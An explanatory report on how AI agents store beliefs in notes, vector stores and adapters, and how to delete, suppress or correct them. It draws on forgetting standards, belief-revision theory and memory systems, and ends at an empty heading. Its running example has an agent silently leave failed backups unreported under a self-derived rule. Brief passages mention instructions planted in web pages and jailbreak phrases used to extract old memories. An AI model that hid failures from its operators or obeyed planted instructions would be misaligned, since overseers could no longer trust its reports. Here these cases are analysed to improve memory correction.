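# Deleting or correcting one belief in an AI agent's memory: text notes, vector stores and learned weights

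## Where an agent keeps what it believes

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model (a system trained to continue text) chooses what to do next. The agent reads a request, calls tools such as a search engine or a command line, reads the results, and continues until the task is done. Agent memory is whatever the program keeps from one session to use in later ones, such as a user's preferences or the reason last month's migration failed. Some of this information is wrong when it is stored, and much more goes out of date. So the people who run agents fairly often need to remove or correct one item without changing the rest.

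A belief here is a fact or conclusion held in memory that can change what the agent says or does. Using the word doesn't imply that the agent is conscious. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants notice that their memories are out of date, and it uses the word in nearly the same sense. There, a belief is an assistant's best understanding of some attribute of its user, such as where she lives, given the conversation so far.

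An agent's belief is hard to correct because it is rarely stored in a single place. This results from how language models form memories.

### How a model with fixed weights remembers

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers from which it computes its output. The weights normally stay fixed after that, so a conversation does not alter them. The model's only other source of information is the text in its context window, the limited stretch of text (counted in word fragments called tokens) that it can process at one time. Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem in *Mem0*, which describes a memory system for conversational agents. A user mentions that she is vegetarian and avoids dairy, and when she asks for dinner ideas in the next session, an assistant without memory suggests chicken. They argue that longer windows only postpone the problem, because months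 of conversation will exceed any window, and a detail buried under hours of talk about programming is hard for the model to use even when it still fits.

Developers get round this by keeping the memory outside the model and feeding parts of it back in. A write step picks something out of the session and records it. A store holds the record on disk. Later a retrieval step selects the records that bear on the task in hand, and the program pastes them into the context window, where the model reads them like any other text. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey of the field, write the agent's choice of action as

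$$a_t = \pi(o_t, m_t, Q)$$

where $o_t$ is what the agent observes at step $t$, $Q$ is the task, $m_t$ is whatever the retrieval step returned, and $\pi$ is the policy, here the language model itself, which turns all of this into an action $a_t$. A record on disk that never becomes part of $m_t$ has no influence on that action.

Rewording begins when the agent writes to memory. The Mem0 system gives a language model the newest pair of messages, the ten messages before them and a running summary of the conversation, and prompts it to extract the facts worth keeping. For each fact, the system fetches the ten most similar stored memories. The model then adds the fact, merges it into an existing entry, deletes an entry that the fact contradicts, or does nothing. The store therefore holds a model's paraphrase of what somebody wrote, and the same model decides where to file it by judging what it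 resembles.

### Three formats

Hu and colleagues put every readable record, whether in a file or a database, into one class, which they call token-level memory. That class is too broad for this report because text from a notes file and text from a searchable database reach the context window by different routes, and someone who wants to correct an entry has to trace the route that entry takes.

**Text notes loaded whole.** The simplest memory is a file that the program copies into the context window when a session starts. *How Claude remembers your project*, in Anthropic's documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, describes two kinds: instruction files written by people, and notes that Claude writes itself, with an index file named MEMORY.md at the top. Each session begins with an empty window, into which the program loads the instruction files and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes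 of the index, whichever limit comes first. Longer notes sit in separate files that the agent opens when it needs them. The model reads a line near the top of such a file in every session, whatever the user asks. It may not follow what it reads, since the documentation describes these files as "context, not enforced configuration".

**Entries found by embedding similarity.** Once the notes outgrow the window, the program has to choose among them. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed by a model trained so that texts of similar meaning get similar lists. A vector store is a database that keeps an embedding beside each entry and finds entries by how close their embeddings lie to that of a query. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two lists when one treats them as arrows in space:

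$$\cos(q, e) = \frac{\sum_i q_i e_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i e_i^2}}$$

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when their vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If each text is represented by two numbers, a query at (3, 4) scores 24/25, or 0.96, against an entry at (4, 3), and 0 against an entry at (4, −3). Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

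Many systems combine this score with others. *Generative Agents* (2023), which put 25 simulated villagers in a small game world, ranked each memory by the sum of three scores, each rescaled to between 0 and 1. The scores were the memory's cosine similarity to the present situation, an importance rating from 1 to 10 that the language model assigned when the memory was created, and a recency score that was multiplied by 0.995 for every game hour. The top-ranked memories that fit went into the prompt. Most retrieval-based memories still use this scheme, according to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026).

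The ranking doesn't measure whether an entry is still true. "The check is suspended" and "the check has resumed" concern the same thing in nearly the same words, so their embeddings are probably close together. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, point out more generally that a stale memory can remain highly relevant to a query and so keep being retrieved. The recency term only partly helps, because in *Generative Agents* it counts the hours since a memory was last retrieved, not since it was created. The term falls to about 0.43 before rescaling after a week without use, but each retrieval resets it, so an outdated entry in regular use keeps a high recency score.

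**Weights trained on experience.** Parametric memory is memory stored in trained numerical weights. A developer can create it by training on an agent's logs, which changes either the model's own weights or an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to an otherwise unchanged model. The survey *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists adapters among several kinds of learned memory and judges all of them harder to inspect and edit than memory outside the model. The attraction of parametric memory, according to *MemDefrag* (2026), is that it adds no overhead when the model runs. Nothing has to be searched for or pasted into the context window.

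In the formula above, text notes and vector entries both act through $m_t$, the retrieved text, while an adapter changes $\pi$. Someone who reads the whole context window can therefore find every note and entry that influenced a decision, but can't see what the adapter contributed.

(Hu and colleagues also recognise latent memory, which consists of a model's internal states, such as the intermediate results that it caches while reading a text. It matters here mainly while a session is still running.)

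### Why one belief ends up in several forms

Developers combine memory formats because each makes up for a weakness in another. Raw transcripts preserve exactly what somebody wrote but are too long to load. A short notes file loads every time but has room for very little. A vector store holds a great deal but returns only what matches a query. A single remark then passes through several formats, which makes the system harder to correct than one that used a single format.

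OpenClaw, a personal-assistant agent, keeps its memory in plain files. OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* describes how the agent appends observations to a dated daily note as it works, while the program saves the session transcript. Both are searchable. A scheduled background process called dreaming then merges material that has repeatedly proved useful into the long-term file, with a reference back to the daily note. The long-term file loads at the start of every session. The design therefore allows one remark about a server to be stored in a transcript, a daily note, a search index and the long-term file.

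Other copies are accidental. Shortly before OpenClaw condenses a long conversation to save space, it prompts the agent to write down anything important that it has not yet saved. The program rejects text that merely repeats the existing note, but according to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, this check does not catch paraphrases, so a reworded fact is saved as a new entry.

An agent's memory may also hold derived entries, such as summaries, rules and plans, which the system produces from earlier entries. *Generative Agents* produced them whenever the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150. The program showed the language model the agent's 100 latest records, asked which three high-level questions they could answer, retrieved memories for each question, and had the model infer general insights from them. It stored each insight, called a reflection, in the same list as the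 raw observations, with pointers to the records behind it, and retrieval treated both alike. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes entries that preserve the original exchange, facts extracted from it, and abstractions built on top.

### The backup example

Suppose a company runs an operations agent that looks after its servers. Every night a separate job checks that the latest backup is complete and readable. One Monday an engineer writes to the agent that "the nightly backup check is suspended", without giving a reason or an end date. By the end of the following week the agent's memory contains the items below.

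| Item | Content | How it reaches a later decision |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | "the nightly backup check is suspended" | The agent searches old transcripts |
| Notes line | "Nightly backup check: suspended." | The notes file loads at every session start |
| First vector entry | "Backup verification is not running at night." | A query comes close enough to it |
| Second vector entry | "Ops has paused the overnight check on backups." | A query comes close enough to it |
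| Third vector entry | "Backup check off; on-call handover moved to Thursday." | A query comes close enough to it |
| Weekly summary | A paragraph on the week's work, with a clause on the suspended check | The agent opens it to catch up on past weeks |
| Derived rule | "failed backups need not be reported" | The list of working rules loads at every session start |
| Adapter | Weights trained on that week's logs | It takes part in every computation while attached |

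The check has since resumed, so every item that records the suspension as current is out of date. The third vector entry also records that the on-call handover moved to Thursday, which is still true and which the team relies on. The summary covers a week of other work that is worth keeping. The adapter was trained on logs that contain the engineer's message and several nights on which the agent saw a backup fail and, following its rule, reported nothing. It may have learned that the check was suspended, the habit of not reporting failed backups, both or neither, and nobody can find out by reading its weights.

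### Why the rule matters more than the fact

The derived rule is further from the engineer's message than any of the readable copies, and it does the most damage. An agent that held only the outdated fact would give a wrong answer if somebody asked whether the check was running, which might not happen for weeks. But the agent applies the rule whenever a backup fails, so nobody hears of the failure. It had poor grounds for the rule even in the first week, since a pause in checking is no reason to keep quiet about a failure discovered another way. The agent keeps applying a stored conclusion whether or not the inference behind it was sound.

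Even if the engineer tells the agent that the check is running again, and the agent updates every copy of that fact, the rule "failed backups need not be reported" remains. It does not contradict "the check is running", so a program that looks for conflicting entries may well miss the pair. OpenClaw advises that a memory which affects later action should record the condition under which it applies, when it expires, and who is behind it. The rule includes none of these details, and it has no date or mention of a suspension.

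Derived entries influence an agent's behaviour, an observation that is old by this field's standards. In *Generative Agents*, a villager named Klaus had to choose someone he knew to spend an hour with. With only raw observations in memory, he chose Wolfgang, the dormitory neighbour he ran into most often. After the program added reflections, including one that Klaus was passionate about research, he chose Maria, who also did research.

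There is also some evidence that agents can have the right fact and still act on the old one. Chao and colleagues built 400 scenarios in which a later remark implicitly overturns an earlier one. For example, a user who cycles to work every day mentions, months later, a broken leg. For each scenario they asked whether the old belief still held, made a request that took the old belief for granted, and made an ordinary request whose right answer depended on the change, such as one for this week's commuting plan. The best model they evaluated handled 55.2% of the 1,200 queries correctly, and systems often retrieved the newer remark without acting on it. That figure does not carry over to the operations agent, because the scenarios come from everyday life and leave the model to infer the change, whereas the engineer could simply announce that the check is back. The failure to act on a retrieved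 fact plausibly does carry over, because the agent would still have to work out for itself that "the check has resumed" means it should start reporting failures again.

The rule may also fail without anyone noticing. It enters the context window as text, and the model may follow it one night and report a failure despite it the next. An engineer who saw only that report would reasonably think the agent was working properly.

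## What it means for a belief to be gone

One report of a failed backup doesn't show that the agent has dropped its rule, so the engineer needs a better test of whether her correction worked. The right test depends on what she wanted the correction to do. Memory systems offer several operations under names like "forget" and "delete", and many of them leave the old belief on disk.

### Deletion, suppression, replacement and expiry

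Deletion takes a belief out of storage. Suppression leaves it in storage and stops the agent from retrieving or stating it. Replacement stores a new value that takes precedence over the old one, which may remain in storage. Expiry stops a belief from applying after some date, or gradually lowers its retrieval rank, without replacing it.

*LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026), a memory layer for coding agents, separates replacement from deletion by storing each value with the period during which it held. Suppose a user says on day 1 that a payments service runs on PostgreSQL 14, and a migration log shows PostgreSQL 16 on day 9. LEDGER ends the old entry's period and adds a new entry. On day 10, a question about the current version returns 16, and a question about day 6 still returns 14. If the user then asks the agent to forget the database, LEDGER erases both entries, and neither question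 gets an answer. It keeps only a tombstone, a marker recording that somebody deleted an item but not what it was. Earlier snapshots, cached responses and run logs remain until the operator clears them separately.

LEDGER entries have no expiry date. The system ignores dates written in the text and closes an entry only when a newer value arrives, so a message that the check is off "until Friday" would still count as current the following Monday. Other systems let memories fade. Nguyen and colleagues describe one that lowers the resolution of older records, which they class as forgetting rather than deletion because some version of the memory stays in storage. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with persistent state, similarly calls forgetting "a retrieval edit, not an erasure", and the right query can still bring back a faded entry.

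An agent that gives the right answer after a correction may still reveal the old one, so replacement can be mistaken for deletion. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems, and a model that reread the whole conversation, on 135 forget requests. Some requests asked for an old value to be replaced with a new one. With the two stronger of the three language models tested, every system scored at least 61.9% on questions about the new value. But under indirect questions, role play or jailbreak phrases, no system withheld the old value more than 30.5% of the time.

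Suppression and deletion are just as easy to confuse in trained weights. Attempts to make a model forget training data are usually called *machine unlearning*. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) divides the methods into those that remove the data's influence on the weights and those that only hold back certain outputs. It warns that treating the two as interchangeable leads to confusion about what a method can do for legal compliance.

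### Five standards

Below are five standards for calling a belief gone, ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to meet.

1. **Storage.** The words of the belief no longer occur in the store.
2. **Retrieval.** No query returns the belief, in any wording.
3. **Statement.** The agent does not state the belief, however one asks.
4. **Action.** The agent does not act on the belief.
5. **Counterfactual.** The agent is as it would have been had it never received the belief.

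If the engineer searches the agent's memory for "suspended" and deletes every match, she meets the storage standard for that word. But all three vector entries remain, because they use "not running", "paused" and "off" instead. Even after she deletes those, the adapter may still lead the agent to say that the check is off. And even if the agent never mentions the check again, it can still leave failed backups unreported.

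The standards in this list don't strictly build on one another. An entry that the program has flagged as hidden meets the retrieval standard but fails the storage standard. Ohrimenko (2026) accepts this kind of deletion in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* because her aim is to keep the message out of the model's context. That seems adequate for an outdated fact about backups, but less so for a medical record that somebody could copy from the disk. An agent can also stop acting on a belief but still repeat it when asked. Only the counterfactual standard includes the others, and only if the belief had no other way of reaching the agent.

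An agent's assurance that a belief is gone satisfies none of them. In one of Ohrimenko's examples, a user removed a fact from the saved memories of Microsoft's assistant Copilot and asked it to forget the fact. Copilot replied that it would not retain the information, but referred to it in a later answer because the chat history still contained it.

### The counterfactual standard in symbols

Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, treat a running agent as a machine that moves from one state to the next as observations arrive:

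$$R_t = F(R_{t-1}, o_t; \theta)$$

Here $R_t$ is the agent's state after step $t$, including its working memory and unfinished plans, $o_t$ is again its observation at that step, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The function $F$ covers both the model's computation and the program around it. Let $z$ be the item to forget and $\tau$ the step at which it arrived. Now strike $z$ from the observation at $\tau$, leave every other observation alone, and run $F$ again from the same starting state. Call the final state of this second history $R_T^{-z}$. An operator $U$, meaning any procedure that takes the real final state and the item to forget, is exact if and only if

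$$U(R_T, z) = R_T^{-z}$$

Models usually pick their words partly at random, so two agents in the same state may behave differently. For that case Yao and colleagues compare probabilities of future behaviour:

$$D\big(P_A(\cdot \mid U(R_T, z)),\; P_A(\cdot \mid R_T^{-z})\big) \le \varepsilon$$

$P_A$ is the probability distribution over what the agent does next, $D$ measures the distance between two such distributions, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance we tolerate. Yao and colleagues meet the standard by replaying the session from just before $z$ arrived.

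In the backup example, $z$ is the engineer's sentence and $\tau$ is the Monday on which she wrote it. If she mentioned the suspension again on Wednesday, that message stays in the second history and the agent learns the fact two days late, so in practice $z$ has to cover every mention. The definition also keeps other people's messages as they were, even those they would have written differently without $z$. Yao and colleagues list this among the definition's limits.

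Cryptographers had already disagreed about how much of the outside world to hold fixed. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, 2020) proposed that deletion should "leave no trace". It compared a real world, in which a person hands over data and later has it deleted, with an ideal world in which that person stays silent. Both the data collector's memory and everything that third parties saw had to be nearly the same in the two worlds. *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2022) objected that no public bulletin board could comply, since other people read the posts before their author deletes them. Under its alternative, the collector's later state may depend on the deleted data only through effects the data has already had on other people. If Bob has copied Alice's post, for example,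 his copy stays. Yao and colleagues make much the same choice by keeping the other observations fixed. This is sensible for an agent, because the engineer's colleagues have already read last week's report and deletion cannot change that.

The weights $\theta$ are not part of $R_t$, so this definition does not cover the adapter. The natural counterpart is to require that the adapter was trained without the offending logs, but nobody can confirm this by inspecting its weights. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that training with and without a given piece of data can produce the same weights, and concludes that unlearning can be defined only by the procedure used.

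### Four hard cases

Xie and colleagues point out that if a test checks only whether the target fact disappears, a system can get a perfect score by never storing the fact, wiping its whole memory, or refusing every related question. A fourth case is an agent that acts on a belief without mentioning it. The table applies the five standards to all four cases.

| System | Storage | Retrieval | Statement | Action | Counterfactual |
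|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never stored the fact | Meets | Meets | Meets | Meets | Meets |
| Wipes everything | Meets | Meets | Meets | Meets | Fails |
| Refuses every question | Fails | Fails | Meets | May fail | Fails |
| Obeys a revoked preference silently | May meet | May meet | Meets | Fails | Fails |

A system that never stored the fact, and was never influenced by it, rightly meets even the counterfactual standard, because there is nothing to remove. But it hasn't shown that it can forget. This happens in practice, which is why Xie and colleagues ran a control version of each conversation without the request to forget. In those controls, the memory system LangMem, running on the model Qwen3-32B, could recall only 21.9% of the target facts.

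Wiping everything fails the counterfactual standard because an agent that had never heard of the suspension would still know that the on-call handover moved to Thursday. Ohrimenko's definition of deletion also rules out wiping everything. It requires removing the message and everything the model wrote under its influence, while keeping all other messages. Her definition differs slightly from the counterfactual standard because it would remove the whole weekly summary, whereas an agent that never received the message would have written the summary without that one clause.

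Refusals are common enough to distort scores. When the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reread whole conversations, 66 of its 81 failures to preserve unrelated facts were blanket replies that it didn't have the information. When Xie and colleagues counted a forget request as passed only if every check succeeded, no system passed more than 1.5% of the requests, and most passed none. This test is strict, because one wrong answer about an unrelated fact fails the whole request.

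Silent obedience, in which an agent keeps acting on a belief without stating it, is the case closest to the backup rule. Yao and colleagues tested agents that had undergone several common methods of forgetting after a preference excluding a provider was revoked. The agents still avoided that provider in 80 to 100% of episodes, without ever stating the preference. An agent that had never received the preference avoided the same provider in 32% of episodes, so a single avoidance doesn't show that an agent is still acting on the preference. Often the only way to tell whether an agent is acting on a belief is to compare it with an agent that never had it.

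### Why a correction needs a different standard

For corrections, it seems wrong to aim for the counterfactual standard and treat the others as easier substitutes. Suppose the backup check resumed on a Thursday and the engineer tells the agent the following Monday. By then the agent has seen several backups fail and reported none of them.

1. Correcting a belief includes putting right what the agent did, or failed to do, because of it.
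2. To put this right, the agent needs to know that it held the belief, during what period, and what it did as a result.
3. An agent that meets the counterfactual standard does not know this, because its state is that of an agent which never held the belief.
4. Therefore an agent that meets the counterfactual standard cannot complete the correction.

Repair needs the record, and an exact deletion carried out first would destroy it. This is true even if correction is only a change of belief and repair is a separate job, as someone might object to premise 1. The premise matters less where the error had no consequences. If the agent had never acted on the suspension, there would be no failures to report, and applying the counterfactual standard would do no harm.

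One objection to premise 2 is that somebody else could keep the record. The engineer might have a log of the failed backups and give the agent a list of dates. That would work, but the agent would then regain the knowledge that it had missed those reports, which an agent that had never believed the error would not have.

Premise 3 follows from the definition. Without the engineer's message, the agent would have had no reason to adopt its rule, so it would presumably have reported each failure. The counterfactual state may therefore contain a record of reports that nobody received. This is worse than a gap in memory because the agent would believe it had already dealt with the failures, and so would have no reason to look again at the notices still in its logs.

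A tombstone doesn't solve the problem either. The agent would learn that something about backups had been deleted, but not which nights to check, and even that strictly breaches the counterfactual standard. There is some evidence that such a notice can still help. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) examines deletion from the working history of coding agents. It found that 67 runs of one agent got stuck in loops when deleting half its tool output left fragments behind, compared with eight when whole turns were deleted and replaced with an explicit notice. The agent sometimes mistook the fragments for damage to the code and tried to repair it. The two conditions also differed in how much text they removed at a time, so the notice may not account for the whole difference.

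A corrected agent should give the new value as current, stop acting on the old value and anything derived from it, and keep a dated record that it once held the old value. Such an agent meets the action standard but fails the storage standard by design, because it should still be able to state the old belief as something it used to think. For this purpose, an old value that resurfaces under questioning is harmless as long as the agent presents it as old, although Xie and colleagues count it as a failure.

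The record needs both the date the fact changed and the date the agent found out. LEDGER treats these as the same date, so it would record the suspension as ending on Monday, when the engineer sent the message, and hide the days on which the agent was wrong. The record should also distinguish a belief that went out of date from one that was never right, as Nguyen and colleagues do with supersession and user correction. The check was in fact suspended for a time, but the rule about failed backups was wrong from the start, so the failures it hid before that Thursday need to be reported too.

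### When the stronger standard is the right one

One objection to this argument is that someone who asks an agent to forget her home address does not want it to keep even a dated record that it used to know the address. In the European Union, the legal basis for such a request is *Article 17 Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles a person to have an organisation erase personal data about them "without undue delay" on certain grounds. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* lists among these grounds withdrawn consent, unlawful processing, and data that is no longer necessary for its original purpose. Article 17 is in a section headed "Rectification and erasure", so the law also distinguishes between correcting a record and erasing it.

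Article 17 does not settle which of the five standards an organisation must meet. Garg and colleagues read the regulation as requiring an organisation to delete the data itself but not what it derived from the data, and they acknowledge that their own definition goes further. Regulators are still gathering facts about practice. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026) reports that 764 organisations answered questions from 32 authorities about how they apply the right to erasure. Article 17 mostly does not apply to the fact about the backup check, which concerns servers rather than a person, although the stored message may include the engineer's name.

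Planted content is the other case where the operator has good reason to want the agent as it would have been had it never read the material. An attacker can hide an instruction in a web page that the agent reads, and a detector may flag it only after the agent has worked it into its notes and plans. Keeping a memory entry that quotes the instruction as a past error would expose the model to it again.

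The reply is right about both cases, but the argument about corrections still holds because it depends on why somebody wants the belief gone. Ohrimenko lists sensitive data and obsolete data together as reasons for deletion. A system that handles both with one operation will either retain too much of the sensitive address or delete too much of the record of the error.

Even when erasing a belief is justified, the agent may already have acted on it. If it sent parcels to the address or followed the planted instruction, somebody has to be able to find out and repair the damage. Ding and colleagues hold that an agent's outside commitments must stay traceable to the stored state that authorised them. Garg and colleagues note that the law sometimes requires an organisation to keep data, such as payment records that are evidence in a trial. The operator can reconcile these demands with erasure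 by keeping whatever record the law permits where the agent can't read it.

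## Beliefs that follow from other beliefs

Deleting a sentence removes the belief it expresses only if nothing else leads the agent to infer that belief again. An engineer might delete the rule "failed backups need not be reported" but miss the line in the notes about a suspended check. The agent originally inferred the rule from that line, and it can do so again the next time a backup fails.

Logicians call the study of such changes belief revision. The standard theory is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. In *From Doyle to AGM*, Almeida and Casals (2026) trace how the theory grew out of earlier computer programs and what it left out.

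### Contraction and revision

Let $K$ be everything the agent believes, and let $Cn$ stand for "all the logical consequences of". AGM assumes that $K = Cn(K)$, so the agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs. To add a belief $p$ without checking for conflicts, it takes all the consequences of $K$ and $p$ together, written $K + p$. Contraction, $K - p$, gives up $p$. Revision, $K * p$, adds $p$ and gives up whatever conflicts with it, which amounts to a contraction followed by an addition:

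$$K * p = (K - \neg p) + p$$

When the engineer writes that the check is running, the agent should therefore first give up its belief that the check is not running. AGM sets conditions, called postulates, on how it may do so. Three of the postulates for contraction matter most here.

- **Success.** After the agent gives up $p$, $p$ no longer follows from what it still believes. (Logical truths are exempt, since they follow from anything.)
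- **Inclusion.** Giving up a belief adds no new ones: $K - p \subseteq K$.
- **Recovery.** If the agent gives up $p$ and then adds it back, it regains everything it believed before: $K \subseteq (K - p) + p$.

In the backup example, let $a$ be "the check is suspended" and $r$ be the rule that failed backups need not be reported. The agent believes $a$ and the conditional $a \to r$. Together they imply $r$, so to give up $r$ the agent must drop one of them, but logic alone doesn't determine which. *Distance Semantics for Belief Revision* notes that many revisions satisfy the AGM postulates. The theory leaves the choice to a ranking of beliefs by how firmly the agent should hold them, and Almeida and Casals observe that the theory offers little guidance on where to get that ranking.

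Dropping either $a$ or the conditional would satisfy the success postulate, but what the engineer knows about them gives her reason to drop both. The suspension has ended, so $a$ is out of date, and the conditional was a bad inference from the start. If she drops only $a$, the agent will adopt the rule again the next time somebody suspends the check.

Dropping the conditional is awkward because it probably isn't written anywhere. A language model made the inference while writing the rule. The engineer would do better to add a line that contradicts the conditional, such as "report every failed backup, whether or not the nightly check is running".

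### What the agent stored and what merely follows

AGM's assumption that $K = Cn(K)$ hides the difference between a premise and a conclusion. Compare an agent that was told $a$ and $a \to r$ with one that was told $a$ and $r$ separately. Their beliefs have exactly the same consequences:

$$Cn(\{a,\; a \to r\}) = Cn(\{a,\; r\})$$

The first pair, $a$ and $a \to r$, implies $r$. The second pair, $a$ and $r$, implies $a \to r$, because in this logic a conditional holds whenever its second half does. So AGM represents both agents by the same set $K$. When $a$ is removed, we want the first agent to lose $r$ and the second to keep it, but $K$ gives no reason to treat them differently.

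Sven Ove Hansson and others therefore developed a version of the theory for belief bases, which are finite lists of the sentences an agent explicitly holds. The agent works out the consequences of these sentences as needed. Deleting $a$ from the base $\{a,\; a \to r\}$ leaves only the conditional, so $r$ no longer follows. If the base is $\{a,\; r\}$, $r$ remains after $a$ is deleted.

A base is a much better model of an agent's memory than a logically closed set. A closed set nearly always has infinitely many members, so no program can store it sentence by sentence, as *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically* (2021) points out. Language models also don't draw every consequence of what they read. The operations agent, for example, could have held $a$ for weeks without inferring anything about failed backups.

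But agents also save their conclusions. Once the operations agent has saved its rule, the base is $\{a,\; a \to r,\; r\}$. Deleting $a$ leaves $r$ in place because $r$ is now a separate entry, and nothing in the base records that $r$ was added only because of $a$.

### The dispute over recovery

The recovery postulate is meant to prevent excessive loss. Without it, an agent could respond to any request to give up one of its beliefs by forgetting everything except logical truths, and still satisfy success, inclusion and every other basic AGM postulate for contraction.

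But recovery also forces the agent to keep some strange beliefs. Suppose the agent gives up $r$ by dropping $a$. If adding $r$ back must restore $a$, the agent must keep the conditional $r \to a$, "if failed backups need not be reported, then the check is suspended". A month later, the company installs a service that reports failed backups, and a manager tells the agent that it no longer needs to report them. The agent adds $r$ and infers from $r \to a$ that the check is suspended, although nobody has mentioned the check.

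A belief base avoids this. After the agent drops $a$, the base is $\{a \to r\}$, and adding $r$ gives $\{a \to r,\; r\}$, from which $a$ doesn't follow. This is the right answer, though it violates recovery. *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) reports that Makinson himself wrote in 1987 that recovery was the only basic postulate "open to query", and that Hansson and André Fuhrmann separately argued against it in 1991.

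Something still has to stop the agent from forgetting everything. Hansson's replacement, called core-retainment, permits an agent to lose a belief $q$ while giving up $p$ only if $q$ helped to imply $p$. In symbols, the base $B$ must have some part $B'$ such that

$$p \notin Cn(B') \quad \text{but} \quad p \in Cn(B' \cup \{q\})$$

This seems the better standard for agent memory. The date of the on-call handover doesn't help imply that the check is suspended, so an agent that gives up its belief in the suspension has to keep the date. The agent also doesn't have to keep conditionals like $r \to a$ in reserve.

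### Kumiho: a memory system based on the theory

Park applies belief revision to a memory system called Kumiho. Kumiho stores each entry as a chain of versions, which it never alters, and marks the current version with a movable tag. The agent's belief base is the content of all the tagged versions. To revise a belief, Kumiho adds a new version and moves the tag to it. To contract (give up) a belief, it removes the tag from every version that contains the belief, or marks the entry as deprecated so that searches skip it.

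Nguyen and colleagues discuss this under deletion, but the old text remains and an operator can retrieve it, so it counts as suppression in this report. Suppression is suitable for correcting a belief but not for meeting a request to erase one.

Kumiho's contraction covers only what an entry states explicitly. If $a$ and $a \to r$ are in separate entries and the agent has to give up $r$, Kumiho changes neither entry, and $r$ still follows from them. Park chose this deliberately to avoid working out consequences. The choice is understandable because, according to Almeida and Casals, AGM revision is co-NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly for large memories in the worst case.

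Park claims to prove that Kumiho satisfies five AGM postulates for revision and two of Hansson's conditions for contraction, including core-retainment. The proofs cover memories made up of simple facts, such as "backup check, status, suspended". The proofs that the revised base contains the new belief and that it contains nothing else new are straightforward, but others have gaps.

The proof of core-retainment fails when one version contains several beliefs. Take the vector entry "Backup check off; on-call handover moved to Thursday". Giving up the belief that the backup check is off removes the tag from the whole version, so the agent also loses the belief about the handover. Core-retainment allows that second loss only if the handover belief helped imply that the check was off. Park concedes that adding the second belief back doesn't restore the first, but argues that it is enough for the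 two to have been in the same version. That is a different and much weaker condition. The proof works if each entry holds a single belief, which Kumiho permits.

Two of the proofs for revision also conflict. To show that revision never produces a contradiction, Park treats any two different simple facts as logically independent, so "suspended" and "running" count as compatible. Under vacuity, another of the five postulates, the agent may not drop anything when the new belief is compatible with the old ones, so it would have to keep both. Kumiho correctly drops the older value, but the logic used in the proofs doesn't explain why it may. Because of the same assumption, Kumiho's guarantee of consistency still allows an agent to believe under one heading that the check is running and under another that it is suspended.

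Park also argues for two further AGM postulates, which concern revising by several beliefs at once, but says these arguments fall short of proof. Kumiho passed all 49 test scenarios that Park ran for the seven postulates with claimed proofs. Such tests can show that the program meets its specification in the cases tried, but they can't fix an error in a proof.

### Keeping the reasons

Kumiho can also record that one entry depends on another. If a user who liked warm colours comes to prefer cool ones, Kumiho can list the earth-toned palette that the agent chose because of the old preference. The agent then decides whether to change the palette.

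Jon Doyle's 1979 truth maintenance system went further and withdrew such conclusions automatically. It stored each belief with the reasons for it. When a belief lost its last reason, the system stopped treating it as believed, then checked the beliefs that depended on it in the same way. If the operations agent had recorded that $r$ depended on $a$, withdrawing $a$ would have withdrawn $r$ too, even though $r$ had its own entry.

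An agent can also use the reasons to tell when a conclusion should stay. Suppose the company had installed its failure-reporting service before the check resumed. The rule would then have two reasons, so it should stay when the suspension ends. An agent that deletes everything it ever derived from $a$ would start sending duplicate reports.

A second reason counts only if it is independent. The weekly summary mentions the suspended check, so an agent looking for evidence might cite it in support of $a$. But that fact came from the engineer's message. If the agent accepts the summary as a separate reason, the belief supports itself and nothing will remove it.

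Doyle's system needed somebody to supply the reasons, and agents often don't record them. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, try to recover them afterwards. Their system, StateGraph, looks for pairs of entries that might be connected, for instance because they concern the same task or one contains a word like "since". It then uses a language model to check whether the second entry would still hold if the first were no longer true and all other evidence stayed the same. If not, StateGraph records a strict dependency. When the first entry later fails, StateGraph searches for an independent reason to keep the second and withdraws it only if it finds none. If the first entry only contributed to the second and no other support remains, StateGraph marks the second as uncertain.

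Wang and colleagues wrote 50 test cases, including 40 in which a change to one entry affected others that depended on it. They scored each system on how well it identified the entries to withdraw, penalising both misses and false alarms. StateGraph scored 79.5%, against 64.3% for their reimplementation of CUPMem, the memory system from *STALE*, and 49.8% for Mem0. When they switched off StateGraph's search for independent reasons to keep an entry, wrongful withdrawals rose from 5.2% to 21.0%.

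That increase supports Doyle's principle that a conclusion should be withdrawn only when its last supporting reason is gone. The evidence is thin, though. Wang and colleagues did no significance tests, used only one language model, and no longer know how many times they ran each configuration. StateGraph's first step also found only 62.5% of the dependencies that annotators had marked, so it could not follow the rest. The same language model both proposes and judges each dependency. If it treats a suspended check as a valid reason not to report failures, its judgments about what other reasons would be valid are doubtful.

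### Corrections in the weights

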